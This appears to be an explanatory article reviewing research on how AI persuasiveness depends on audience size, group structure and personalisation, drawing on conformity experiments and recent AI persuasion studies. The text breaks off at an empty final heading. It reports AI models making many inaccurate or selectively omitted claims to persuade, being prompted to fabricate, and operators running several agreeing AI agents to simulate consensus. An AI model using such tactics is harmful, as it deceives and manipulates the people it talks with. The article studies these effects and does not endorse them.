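# How audience size and structure affect the persuasiveness of AI systems

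## What audience size and structure mean for persuasion

Persuasion is the deliberate attempt to change what other people believe, favour or intend to do by communicating with them. When a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, argues for a position, people who talk with it tend to move towards that position. Researchers have mostly studied conversations between one person and one model. But a model may also answer in a group chat or reply under a public post, and one operator can run several AI characters that all express the same opinion.

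These arrangements differ in audience size and audience structure. Size is the number of people who receive a persuader's message. Structure is who sees which message, who sees the others' reactions, and who can talk to whom. The two can vary separately. A chatbot that holds ten thousand separate conversations has a large audience, but each person sees only their own conversation. A chatbot in a family group chat may have an audience of six, who can all see one another's replies.

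### What a private conversation combines

In one-to-one persuasion, one AI system tries to change one person's view in a private conversation. The conversation is interactive, so the system can answer objections as the listener raises them. The system can also tailor its arguments or wording to what it knows about the listener. Because the conversation is private, the listener cannot see how other people react, and no third party can contradict the system. When a private conversation changes someone's mind, any of these properties may be the cause.

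Researchers can isolate the effect of interactivity by comparing a conversation with a static message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compares the two on political issues. Some participants talked with a model, while others read a 200-word message from the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with its GPT-4.5, gaps of 2.94 and 3.60 percentage points. Those figures imply that the message alone produced about two thirds of the conversation's effect, and a persuader can send a message to an audience of any size.

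Studies do not always find that conversation persuades better than a single message. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a randomised trial, compared a chatbot with a single AI-written message and with no message. Compared with no message, the chatbot raised people's intention to take a stool test by 12.9 points and the single message raised it by 11.9. The estimated difference between the two was 1.04 points (95% confidence interval −3.42 to 5.49), so either format could still have a modest advantage. For colonoscopy, the single message did slightly better, again within the margin of error. Perhaps people who already partly accept a medical recommendation have few objections for a chatbot to answer.

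Interactivity and tailoring need not go together either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers twelve comparisons between models and human persuaders from seven studies. Five used live conversation, and only one of those five used personalisation. The coding scheme includes the model, the topic, the length of the text and the source of the participants, among other things, but not whether anyone else was present, which suggests that researchers have rarely varied this.

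### Measuring the effect on one person and on many

A typical experiment starts by asking participants for their opinion of, say, a proposed tax on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each participant to a treatment group, which talks with a model that argues for the tax, or a control group, which has no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone answers the question again. The persuasive effect is the average final opinion in the treatment group minus the average in the control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, and the control group accounts for opinions that change for other reasons, such as the news or second thoughts. If the treatment group's average rises from 50 to 60 while the control group's rises from 50 to 52, the persuasive effect is 8 points.

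Hölbling and colleagues describe experiments that measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour, using five-point, seven-point or 101-point scales or a simple yes or no. Some experiments only ask how convincing a message seems, which may overstate its real influence. Dividing each effect by the spread of the answers puts the results on a common scale, but a change in attitude is still not equivalent to a change in behaviour.

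Timing also matters because persuasive effects fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the effects of both AI and human persuaders decayed substantially within months, and that an effect on donations was no longer detectable at follow-up.

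Persuasion is harder to measure in groups because members see one another's reactions. If ten people read the same group chat, their answers are not ten independent pieces of evidence. A careful experiment therefore assigns whole groups at random and accounts for the similarity of answers within each group.

The effect per person also differs from total influence, which depends on how many people the persuader reaches. Suppose the model with the 8-point effect argues in a group chat instead and moves each of ten members by 2 points. The effect per person falls by three quarters, but the total movement rises from 8 points to 20. A group may therefore still be the better choice for a persuader, even if an experiment correctly finds that the model is less persuasive there.

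At the scale of online media, how many people a system reaches may well matter more than how persuasive it is per exposure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that exposure to digital content varies far more than persuasiveness per exposure does, and that a highly persuasive system may still fail to reach its targets. A system's net influence also depends on what it displaces. If a conversation with an AI system replaces one with a human canvasser who would have been nearly as convincing, the system has added little influence.

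### Informational and normative influence

In a group, listeners also influence one another, whether or not they mean to. Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) distinguishes two kinds of influence. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is pressure "to conform with the positive expectations of another", which means going along with people to fit in or avoid their disapproval. A juror who changes her vote because eleven others heard the same testimony and interpreted it differently is responding to informational influence. If she changes it because she wants to part from them on good terms, the influence is normative. The two usually occur together, and a person can conform outwardly without being persuaded.

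Deutsch and Gerard used a set-up from the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a classroom in which seven to nine young men say aloud which of three lines on one card is the same length as a line on another. All but one of them are confederates working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all give the same wrong answer. The remaining student answers after hearing almost everyone else.

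The task is easy, and people who judge alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. Against the unanimous majority, 123 students gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices. About a quarter of them never yielded, while others yielded nearly every time. Asch then varied the number of opponents:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (%) | 3.6 | 13.6 | 31.8 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 31.2 |

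A single opponent had almost no effect. Most of the rise came with the second and third, and beyond that extra people hardly mattered.

Breaking the unanimity mattered much more. When one other person in the room answered truthfully, subjects made only a fourth as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. Asch also tried dissenters who were wrong. One whose answer was closer to the truth than the majority's cut the majority's effect by about a third, and one whose answer was even further from the truth brought errors down to 9%. So a dissenter doesn't have to be right to free other people to disagree. When a truthful partner went over to the majority after six trials, errors jumped to about the level found with no partner, but the effect of having a partner lasted longer when the partner left the room instead.

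These experiments measured conformity rather than persuasion, since nobody argued for an answer. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) reports telling the confederates to announce their answers firmly but not to argue with the subject or even look directly at him. The students' spoken answers also didn't show what they privately believed. In interviews afterwards, some who had yielded said they had concluded the others were right, which is informational influence. Others said they had wanted to hide what they thought was a defect in themselves, which looks like normative influence.

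Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate these with 101 students and two series of lines, which gave each student 24 chances to follow a wrong majority of three. Students who sat face to face with the confederates made an average of 7.08 such errors. Students in separate booths, who pressed buttons and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel, made 5.92. That gap is small, and some students had not realised that their answers in the booths were anonymous. The errors that persisted in the booths suggest that much of the influence was informational. But when students in booths were given a shared goal, with theatre tickets for the groups that made the fewest errors, the average more than doubled to 12.47, even though following the majority worked against winning. Seven of the fifteen students in that condition mentioned a sense of obligation to the others.

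Stating a view beforehand, by contrast, strongly reduced errors. Students in the booths who wrote their own answer on a sheet of paper before seeing anyone else's made 1.37 errors, while those who used an erasable pad that nobody else would read made 3.90. People seem to hold to a judgement more firmly once they have written it where others might see it.

### How far the classic results carry

The claim that three opponents are enough is less secure than textbooks suggest. In the psychologist Bibb Latané's later social impact theory, influence keeps growing with the number of sources, but by less each time. The formula is *I* = *sN*<sup>*t*</sup>, where *I* is the influence, *N* the number of sources, *s* a scaling constant and *t* an exponent below one. With *t* at 0.45, a value researchers have used for conformity experiments, going from one source to three multiplies influence by about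 1.6, but Asch's error rate rose almost ninefold over the same step. Rival models therefore use an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then flattens. One plausible reason for the slow start is that people are used to disagreeing with one other person but feel they stand out when they disagree with several at once.

Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, combined 125 experiments that used Asch's line-judgment task. When people answered publicly, conformity rose only weakly with the size of the majority, which gives some support to Asch's finding that the effect plateaus. It rose more steeply when people answered privately. In four experiments that combined a face-to-face majority with private answers, conformity fell as the majority grew, possibly because people become suspicious when a large group agrees on something obviously false. The comparison includes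 few private-answer studies, only fourteen if those with a single opponent are excluded, and apart from Asch's own work no experiment used a majority larger than nine. Bond also notes that Asch's reports disagree about the size of some of his majorities. Since persuasion experiments usually collect opinions in a private questionnaire, it is doubtful that Asch's plateau would apply to several AI voices that agree.

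The basic effect has held up better. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) reviewed 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s but had not vanished. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the experiment with students in Bern and five confederates per group. Subjects gave wrong answers 33% of the time, and 25% of the time when each correct answer earned them a Swiss franc.

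Franzen and Mader then had the confederates answer political questions. 72% of subjects said that trade unions should have more power when the confederates said so, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. Across five questions the average gap was 38 percentage points. The subjects were students among strangers, and the questions were general ones that many may never have considered. They also answered aloud, so the result is again conformity, and it is not known how much of the effect lasted after they left.

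*The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) tested a situation closer to ordinary persuasion, in which people discussed a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. According to Franzen and Mader, 38% of those in the discussions changed their initial opinion, compared with 8% of those who only received written information that contradicted it. The estimate is rough because the study had only 58 participants, and the discussions exposed people to arguments as well as social pressure.

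### Two opposing predictions

One can argue from this evidence that an AI system should be less persuasive in a group than in private. In private, it can choose the argument that suits its one listener and use every reply to address that person's doubts. In a group, the same message has to persuade both someone who worries about cost and someone who worries about fairness, and answering one member's objection may bore the rest. Any member may also object in front of the others, and Asch's results suggest that a lone objector can greatly reduce the influence of apparent agreement. Members who have already stated a view in the chat also have more reason to stick to it.

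The same experiments can also lead to the opposite prediction. If several members visibly accept what the system says, their agreement gives the remaining members evidence that it is right and a social reason to go along. This can happen even if the AI system has no standing in the group, because the pressure comes from the human members.

Agreement among several AI agents is a harder case. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* that an operator can easily run many agents on the same underlying data, so the number of agents has no bearing on their accuracy. Agents also tend to lack the empathy and authority that social influence among people often depends on. Deutsch and Gerard had earlier noted that a "measuring or computing machine" could exert informational influence, but they doubted that this influence could be called normative. Yet people often treat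 conversational machines as social actors, so normative pressure from a group of them is at least possible.

Both predictions can be true of the same group at different times, depending on whether its members see agreement or dissent first. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), which measured attitude change about eating habits, gives an early indication of this. After a friendly warm-up conversation, participants whose AI companion remained unconvinced by the persuader changed their attitudes less than participants who had no companion or whose companion was persuaded.

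## One person in conversation with an AI system

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion. The experiment consisted mostly of private conversations between one person and one model, and compared conversations with static messages. Many people took part more than once, and according to a correction of 4 February 2026, 42,357 people gave 76,977 responses. The University of Oxford's press release, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), had reported nearly 77,000 participants.

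The participants were UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each conversation, a person exchanged typed messages with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a political stance, and rated their agreement with the stance before and after. The 707 stances were balanced between left and right and covered subjects such as healthcare, immigration and housing. Conversations could last from two to ten turns, each consisting of one message from each side. People received the same pay if they left after two turns, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

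### Model size, training and personal data

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Models trained with ten times as much computing power had a persuasive effect 1.59 points larger. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, made a bigger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people about 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are about the same size.

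The researchers also tried to train for persuasion directly. They built a reward model, a second AI system that predicted how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies, and the listener saw only the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.32 points to the effect of two open models, which had averaged 7.3 points without it, but only 0.63 points to the effect of commercial models. For the smaller open model, an earlier version of the paper puts the rise at about 6 to 9 points, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A persuader with modest resources could therefore match some of the best commercial systems of the time.

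Personal data helped much less. The researchers gave some models the listener's initial rating and written reasons for it. In later studies they added details such as age, gender and party, and used these in training as well. On average, personal data added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point. Models without the data could still respond to whatever people revealed about themselves while talking, so the experiment measured only the value of knowing things about the listener in advance, which is one part of tailoring. Researchers disagree about how far the result generalises.

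### Persuasion by volume of claims

Each model also received one of eight instructions about how to persuade. Models told to present many facts and pieces of evidence were the most persuasive, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (arguing for a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views at length before making a case) both depend on attention to the individual, and both did worse than that simple instruction. The researchers caution that people may find these approaches less convincing from an AI system than from a person.

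To see why facts worked, the researchers counted every checkable claim in the conversations, 466,769 in total. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also change a model's tone or structure.

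An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of human professionals, judged 81% of all claims accurate. But with the instruction to use facts, the figure fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the studies. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. Those conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

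The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that more inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive. They also found that instructing one model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

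Arguments made entirely of accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out, as David Rand, a senior author of the study, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Fact-checking each claim separately will not reveal these omissions.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

If persuasion depends on the volume of claims, a model should be more persuasive than even a skilled human, because no human can type as fast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tests this with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 listeners. The researchers released the study in June 2026 and have since revised it under a new title. Listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. In the first three of the four experiments, they discussed UK policy.

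The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific users to debaters, including four world champions, who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies everyone argued about. The best persuaders in every group except the ordinary Prolific users could win up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
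| Ordinary Prolific users | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 models | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

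During coaching, debaters could talk with the AI system that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener's views, and what the AI system would have written at any point in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error (−0.5 to 2.5).

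The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI system wrote 294 words in under a second. In one condition, the researchers limited the AI system to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6). The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and listeners' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell much further than their ratings of how well the partner understood them.

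This is better evidence that volume matters than the *Science* study, because the researchers deliberately restricted the AI system's output. It does not show whether length or speed matters more, since both changed together. A shorter message also has less room to explain its claims, so the number of claims may not account for the whole effect.

Listeners were poor at spotting false claims. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

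The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting each listener donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI system was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the AI system increased donations by 21.3 pence on average and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The canvassers had to type to strangers and could not paste in prepared text, so they might do better on a doorstep. A decision about £1 is also weak evidence about larger gifts.

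When the researchers recontacted people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), published in *Nature*, tested whether AI systems can change people's opinions about candidates they are about to vote for, which might be firmer than their opinions about policies they have rarely considered. Its four experiments took place around the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election, the 2025 Polish presidential election, and a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Conversations of three to five rounds changed people's preferences and voting intentions by considerably more than political advertising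 usually does. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, close to what the *Science* study found for policy opinions.

The effects were larger where party loyalty mattered less. According to *AI can change political opinions*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, support for the Massachusetts measure among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the chatbot argued for it, a larger effect than in the presidential race. These experiments measured preferences and intentions, not votes cast. They also gave the chatbot a few minutes of each voter's attention, which a campaign cannot guarantee.

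### What happens over repeated rounds

Most of these studies measure the effect of a single conversation, but in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paired each quiz taker with the same persuader for ten questions in a row. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader had to argue for the right one on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers knew only that their partner's input might or might not be helpful. They earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for. The study measured influence on decisions with a correct answer, rather than on political or moral opinions.

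People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 percentage points in each direction.

Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, quiz takers were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose an answer when Claude argued for it than when a human did. The gap narrowed by about one point per question, which would leave roughly 4 points by the tenth. A second model, DeepSeek v3, started about 7 points ahead and its lead shrank at a similar rate, although the researchers compared it with the human persuaders from the earlier experiment.

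The decline came almost entirely from questions on which the model argued for the wrong answer, which suggests that people were learning not to trust it. People also followed Claude less often after staying at least 80% confident in a correct answer that Claude had argued against (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise). The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. These analyses were exploratory, and people who resist one bad argument may be better at resisting others. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a single obvious error damages an AI system's credibility more than a person's.

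Liu and colleagues suggest a different reason for Claude's early advantage: it used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", which statistically accounted for some of its lead. The comparison with expert humans does not support this as a general explanation, because the AI systems there used fewer such words than the humans and were still more persuasive. The quiz may have favoured confidence, since a short exchange about a trivia question leaves little room for evidence.

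### Arguing back

Persuasion also depends on how hard the listener resists. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on everyday matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI chatbot and others that they were talking with another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial position. People who believed they were talking with an AI system argued back less and were more persuaded.

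Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to change an AI system's mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Someone with no hope of winning an argument has less reason to think of objections, and so considers the other side's case with less resistance.

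Other evidence on the effect of labels is mixed. FBK Magazine, published by an Italian research foundation, describes an experiment in which people debated an opponent and then guessed whether it was human. Those who thought it was an AI system agreed with it more. But the agreement could have led to the guess, because people who have just changed their minds may prefer to think that a machine persuaded them. In an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, it made no difference whether people thought they were talking with an AI system or a human expert.

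These results are compatible if people also argue less with experts. Tomaino compared an AI system with an ordinary participant, whom most people would feel free to contradict. Even if this effect is large, it probably explains little of the AI systems' lead over the debaters, because listeners in the debater study were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI system.

### Which mechanisms depend on privacy

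In all of these experiments, each participant talked alone with one partner, so any conclusion about crowds is an inference from how the persuasion seems to work.

A model can post a long message full of facts to a group as easily as to one person. How well this would work depends on why a large number of claims persuades people, which the comparison with expert humans does not settle. Perhaps each claim adds a little, or perhaps people treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A third possibility is that more claims make it likelier that a listener comes across one that matters to them. If each claim independently had a one in ten chance of mattering to a listener, the chance that none did would be 28% with 12 claims and 2% with 37. The same would be true for each member of a crowd who read the whole message, so one message could suit a varied audience without tailoring,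 because different people would pick out different parts. However, people in a busy group chat may often skip a 300-word reply.

Personal data are most useful when each person receives a separate message. Based on the *Science* result, a persuader who gives up personalization to address everyone at once loses only about a twentieth of the effect. Losing the ability to answer each person's objections matters more. In a group, the system has to choose whose doubts to answer, although its answer also reaches people who had the same doubts but didn't voice them.

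The reluctance to argue back seems to depend much more on privacy. If people stay quiet because an AI system cannot change its mind, a witness gives them a reason to speak, because they might influence what the witness believes. Someone who would let a doubtful claim pass in private might challenge it in a family chat to stop a relative from believing it. Tomaino's experiments had no witnesses, so this remains a prediction.

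False and selective claims are also more likely to persuade someone in private, though the difference may be smaller than expected. Since listeners could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, adding listeners with the same knowledge would not help much. A group does better if one member knows the subject, or remembers the fact the system left out, and speaks up.

Privacy also limits how far a bad reputation can spread. The quiz takers each learned to discount Claude by noticing its wrong answers themselves. In a shared conversation, one person's discovery could warn everyone. When a system talks with people one at a time, each new listener doesn't know about the wrong answers it has argued for elsewhere.

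## Whether tailoring to personal data adds persuasive force

Tailoring should add more persuasive force when the audience is small, since a message to a group can't suit every member equally well. This assumes that different people respond best to different arguments and that the system can tell which argument suits whom.

### The gain from tailoring

The gain from tailoring is the average persuasive effect when each person gets the message that suits them best, minus the average effect of the best single message for everyone. If *e*<sub>*im*</sub> is the effect of message *m* on person *i*, then

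gain = mean<sub>*i*</sub>(max<sub>*m*</sub> *e*<sub>*im*</sub>) − max<sub>*m*</sub>(mean<sub>*i*</sub> *e*<sub>*im*</sub>).

Suppose a persuader who favours a tax can argue from either cost or fairness, and half the audience responds better to each argument. People move 10 points when they hear the argument that works better on them and 2 points when they hear the other. With tailoring, everyone moves 10 points. Without it, either argument moves half the audience by 10 points and the other half by 2, for an average of 6, so tailoring adds 4 points.

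If both groups move 10 points in response to the cost argument and 2 in response to the fairness argument, tailoring adds nothing, because the persuader can send everyone the cost argument. Tailoring also adds nothing if one group is easier to persuade than the other but both find the same argument stronger.

| Audience | With tailoring | Best single message | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups with different best arguments | 10 | 6 | 4 |
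| The same, but one group is 90% of the audience | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Both groups move 10 for cost and 2 for fairness | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| One group moves 14 for cost and 4 for fairness, the other 6 and 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The gain cannot be negative by this definition, because a persuader who knew everyone's best argument could still send the same argument to everyone. Real persuaders have to guess which argument works best for each person. In the first example, a persuader who guesses right for 80% of people moves them 8.4 points on average. Guessing right half the time works no better than sending a single message, and guessing right less often works worse. So when an experiment finds no gain, either people respond to the same arguments or the model guessed badly.

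### Debates with and without personal data

The clearest evidence that personal data can help persuade people comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific and ran 600 short online debates on 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person debated either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, while others received no personal data. The researchers also sorted the topics into three sets by how strong people's opinions on them tend to be, which made 12 conditions with 50 debates each.

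Participants argued for a randomly assigned side. They had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Before and after the debate, they rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. The researchers used debates between two people without personal data about each other as the baseline. They then estimated how much every other type of opponent changed the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side after the debate.

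| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 30% of people who debated a human finished above a certain level of agreement, 81.2% higher odds would raise that share to about 44%.

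Salvi and colleagues also convert this estimate to a percentage (1.812 divided by 2.812). GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Two equally good persuaders would each score 50%. The figure isn't the share of participants who changed their minds, and it doesn't measure the gain from tailoring, because it compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it.

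To measure the gain from tailoring, we can compare GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives odds about 49% higher with the data, which would be about 60% on the same scale as the 64.4%. The difference is barely statistically significant (*P* = 0.04) and is based on 150 debates of each kind.

The study had no group that skipped the debate, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to move towards the side they had been assigned to argue. Part of GPT-4's lead may therefore have come from stopping people from persuading themselves. In a simpler analysis, its lead over human debaters was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

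GPT-4 with personal data clearly outperformed human debaters on topics where opinions are usually weak or moderate. On topics where opinions are usually strong, the estimate was still +64.2%, but the interval ran from −14.7% to +216.1%. A separate analysis, planned in advance, found a significant effect on all three sets of topics, so the results do not show that strong opinions protect people from tailored arguments. These figures also compare GPT-4 with human debaters, so they do not show on which topics the personal data made the difference.

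How GPT-4 used the data is unclear. Its writing style was nearly the same with or without the data, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data changed which issues it raised. Human debaters with the same information did no better than those without it, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to work out how to use it.

### Tailored messages that did no better

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain in two larger experiments. One was about immigration and had 1,862 participants. The other, with 1,819, was about teachers bringing their social and political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's initial position in one of four ways:

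- a single generic message
- a single message customised to the person's background, including age, religion, occupation, party and ideology
- a six-turn conversation in which the model presented arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model encouraged people to find their own reasons to change their minds

The researchers expected the effects to increase in that order, because customised arguments should suit people better and a conversation should make them think harder about the issue, which psychologists call elaboration. But the effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points, with no clear advantage for customisation or conversation. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no significant effect on immigration. The model that presented arguments in conversation also had the person's background information, so even customisation and conversation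 together didn't beat one generic message.

The *Science* study, which did find an advantage for conversation, had longer conversations than Argyle and colleagues' experiments, in which people spent a few minutes at most.

Their experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points between the types of message. That is small in absolute terms, but the total effects were small too, so the experiments could have missed a gain equal to a third of the effect.

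Argyle and colleagues' customised messages also seem to have made mostly the same case as the generic ones, in different words. In the tax example, both groups would have heard about cost. When another model, GPT-4o, summarised in one sentence the main argument each person received, the summaries overlapped heavily across the four approaches. The researchers wanted this overlap so that they could compare ways of presenting an argument without changing the argument itself. If GPT-4 did raise different issues with different people in Salvi and colleagues' debates, the two sets of results may not conflict.

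The 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues can't settle the disagreement, because it compares AI systems with humans rather than tailored messages with generic ones. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093), but individual results varied widely. Only one estimate, from Salvi and colleagues' experiment, involved personal data. Hölbling and colleagues also analysed model type, subject and format together and found that AI systems did better relative to humans in conversation than with single messages, but they caution that twelve estimates are very few for an analysis with so many factors.

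### Earlier work on microtargeting

Political campaigns call this kind of tailoring microtargeting. It became notorious in 2016, when the head of the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica promoted its supposed success at swaying voters. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts that the firm inferred people's personality traits from their online behaviour and wrote messages to exploit those traits.

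*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 was more persuasive when it tailored messages to readers' political and demographic data. Participants read one message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Messages tailored to the reader's real attributes had an average effect of 4.83 points, compared with 6.20 for untailored messages, a difference within the margin of error. Messages tailored to the wrong attributes had an effect of 3.12 points. Tailoring significantly reduced the effect on two issues, from 11.94 points to 7.29 for sanctions on China and from 8.37 to 5.62 for support for NATO. Giving the model up to nine attributes instead of one made no clear difference.

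One explanation is that people in the same demographic group are not all persuaded most by the same argument. Another is that GPT-4 misjudged them. Hackenburg and Margetts note that training can push models towards the most common opinion in a group, so a message for a Democrat may rely on a stereotype of Democrats and put off readers who don't fit it. When other researchers warned against reading too much into the result, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that it did not show that AI personalisation is ineffective.

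A persuader who tests messages on people first may be better at guessing which ones will persuade. In 2023, Tappin and colleagues used machine learning to match pretested messages to demographic groups. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) reports that targeting in that study was 70% more effective than the best single message, roughly the same proportion as in the first worked example. Hackenburg and Margetts add that the advantage depended on the issue.

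### Five days with a personalised model

All of these experiments gave the persuader a fixed set of facts about a stranger. Many assistants now remember what a user told them in earlier conversations, which could reveal more than those facts do. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of information over five consecutive days. The models had no position to argue for, so the study measured how people used and felt about the advice they received rather than whether it persuaded them.

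The 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a language model for relationship advice on topics such as setting boundaries and showing affection. One group used a model that had no information from previous days' conversations. Another group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their lives, habits and personality. Participants in both personalised groups noticed that the model had more information about them.

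Yet personalisation had no clear effect on how close people felt to the model, how much they said they had confided in it, how comfortable they were asking it for advice or how much they regretted sharing information. It also made no clear difference in a test of over-reliance, in which the model suggested uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Closeness and self-reported confiding increased over the five days, but at similar rates in all three groups. Akbulut and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

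After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the model's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the questionnaire group. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a model seems to know them too soon. But the memory group's model had no stored information to use on the first day. Both personalised models had instructions on how to tailor their replies, and those instructions alone may have changed how the models behaved. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, and the questionnaire group partly caught up.

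In some exploratory results, however, the rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster among those whose model had a memory than among those whose model had none. People whose model had a memory also accepted more of its plausible suggestions in the household-object test. If these results hold up, memory might help a persuader indirectly by getting people to disclose more.

### Why the results differ

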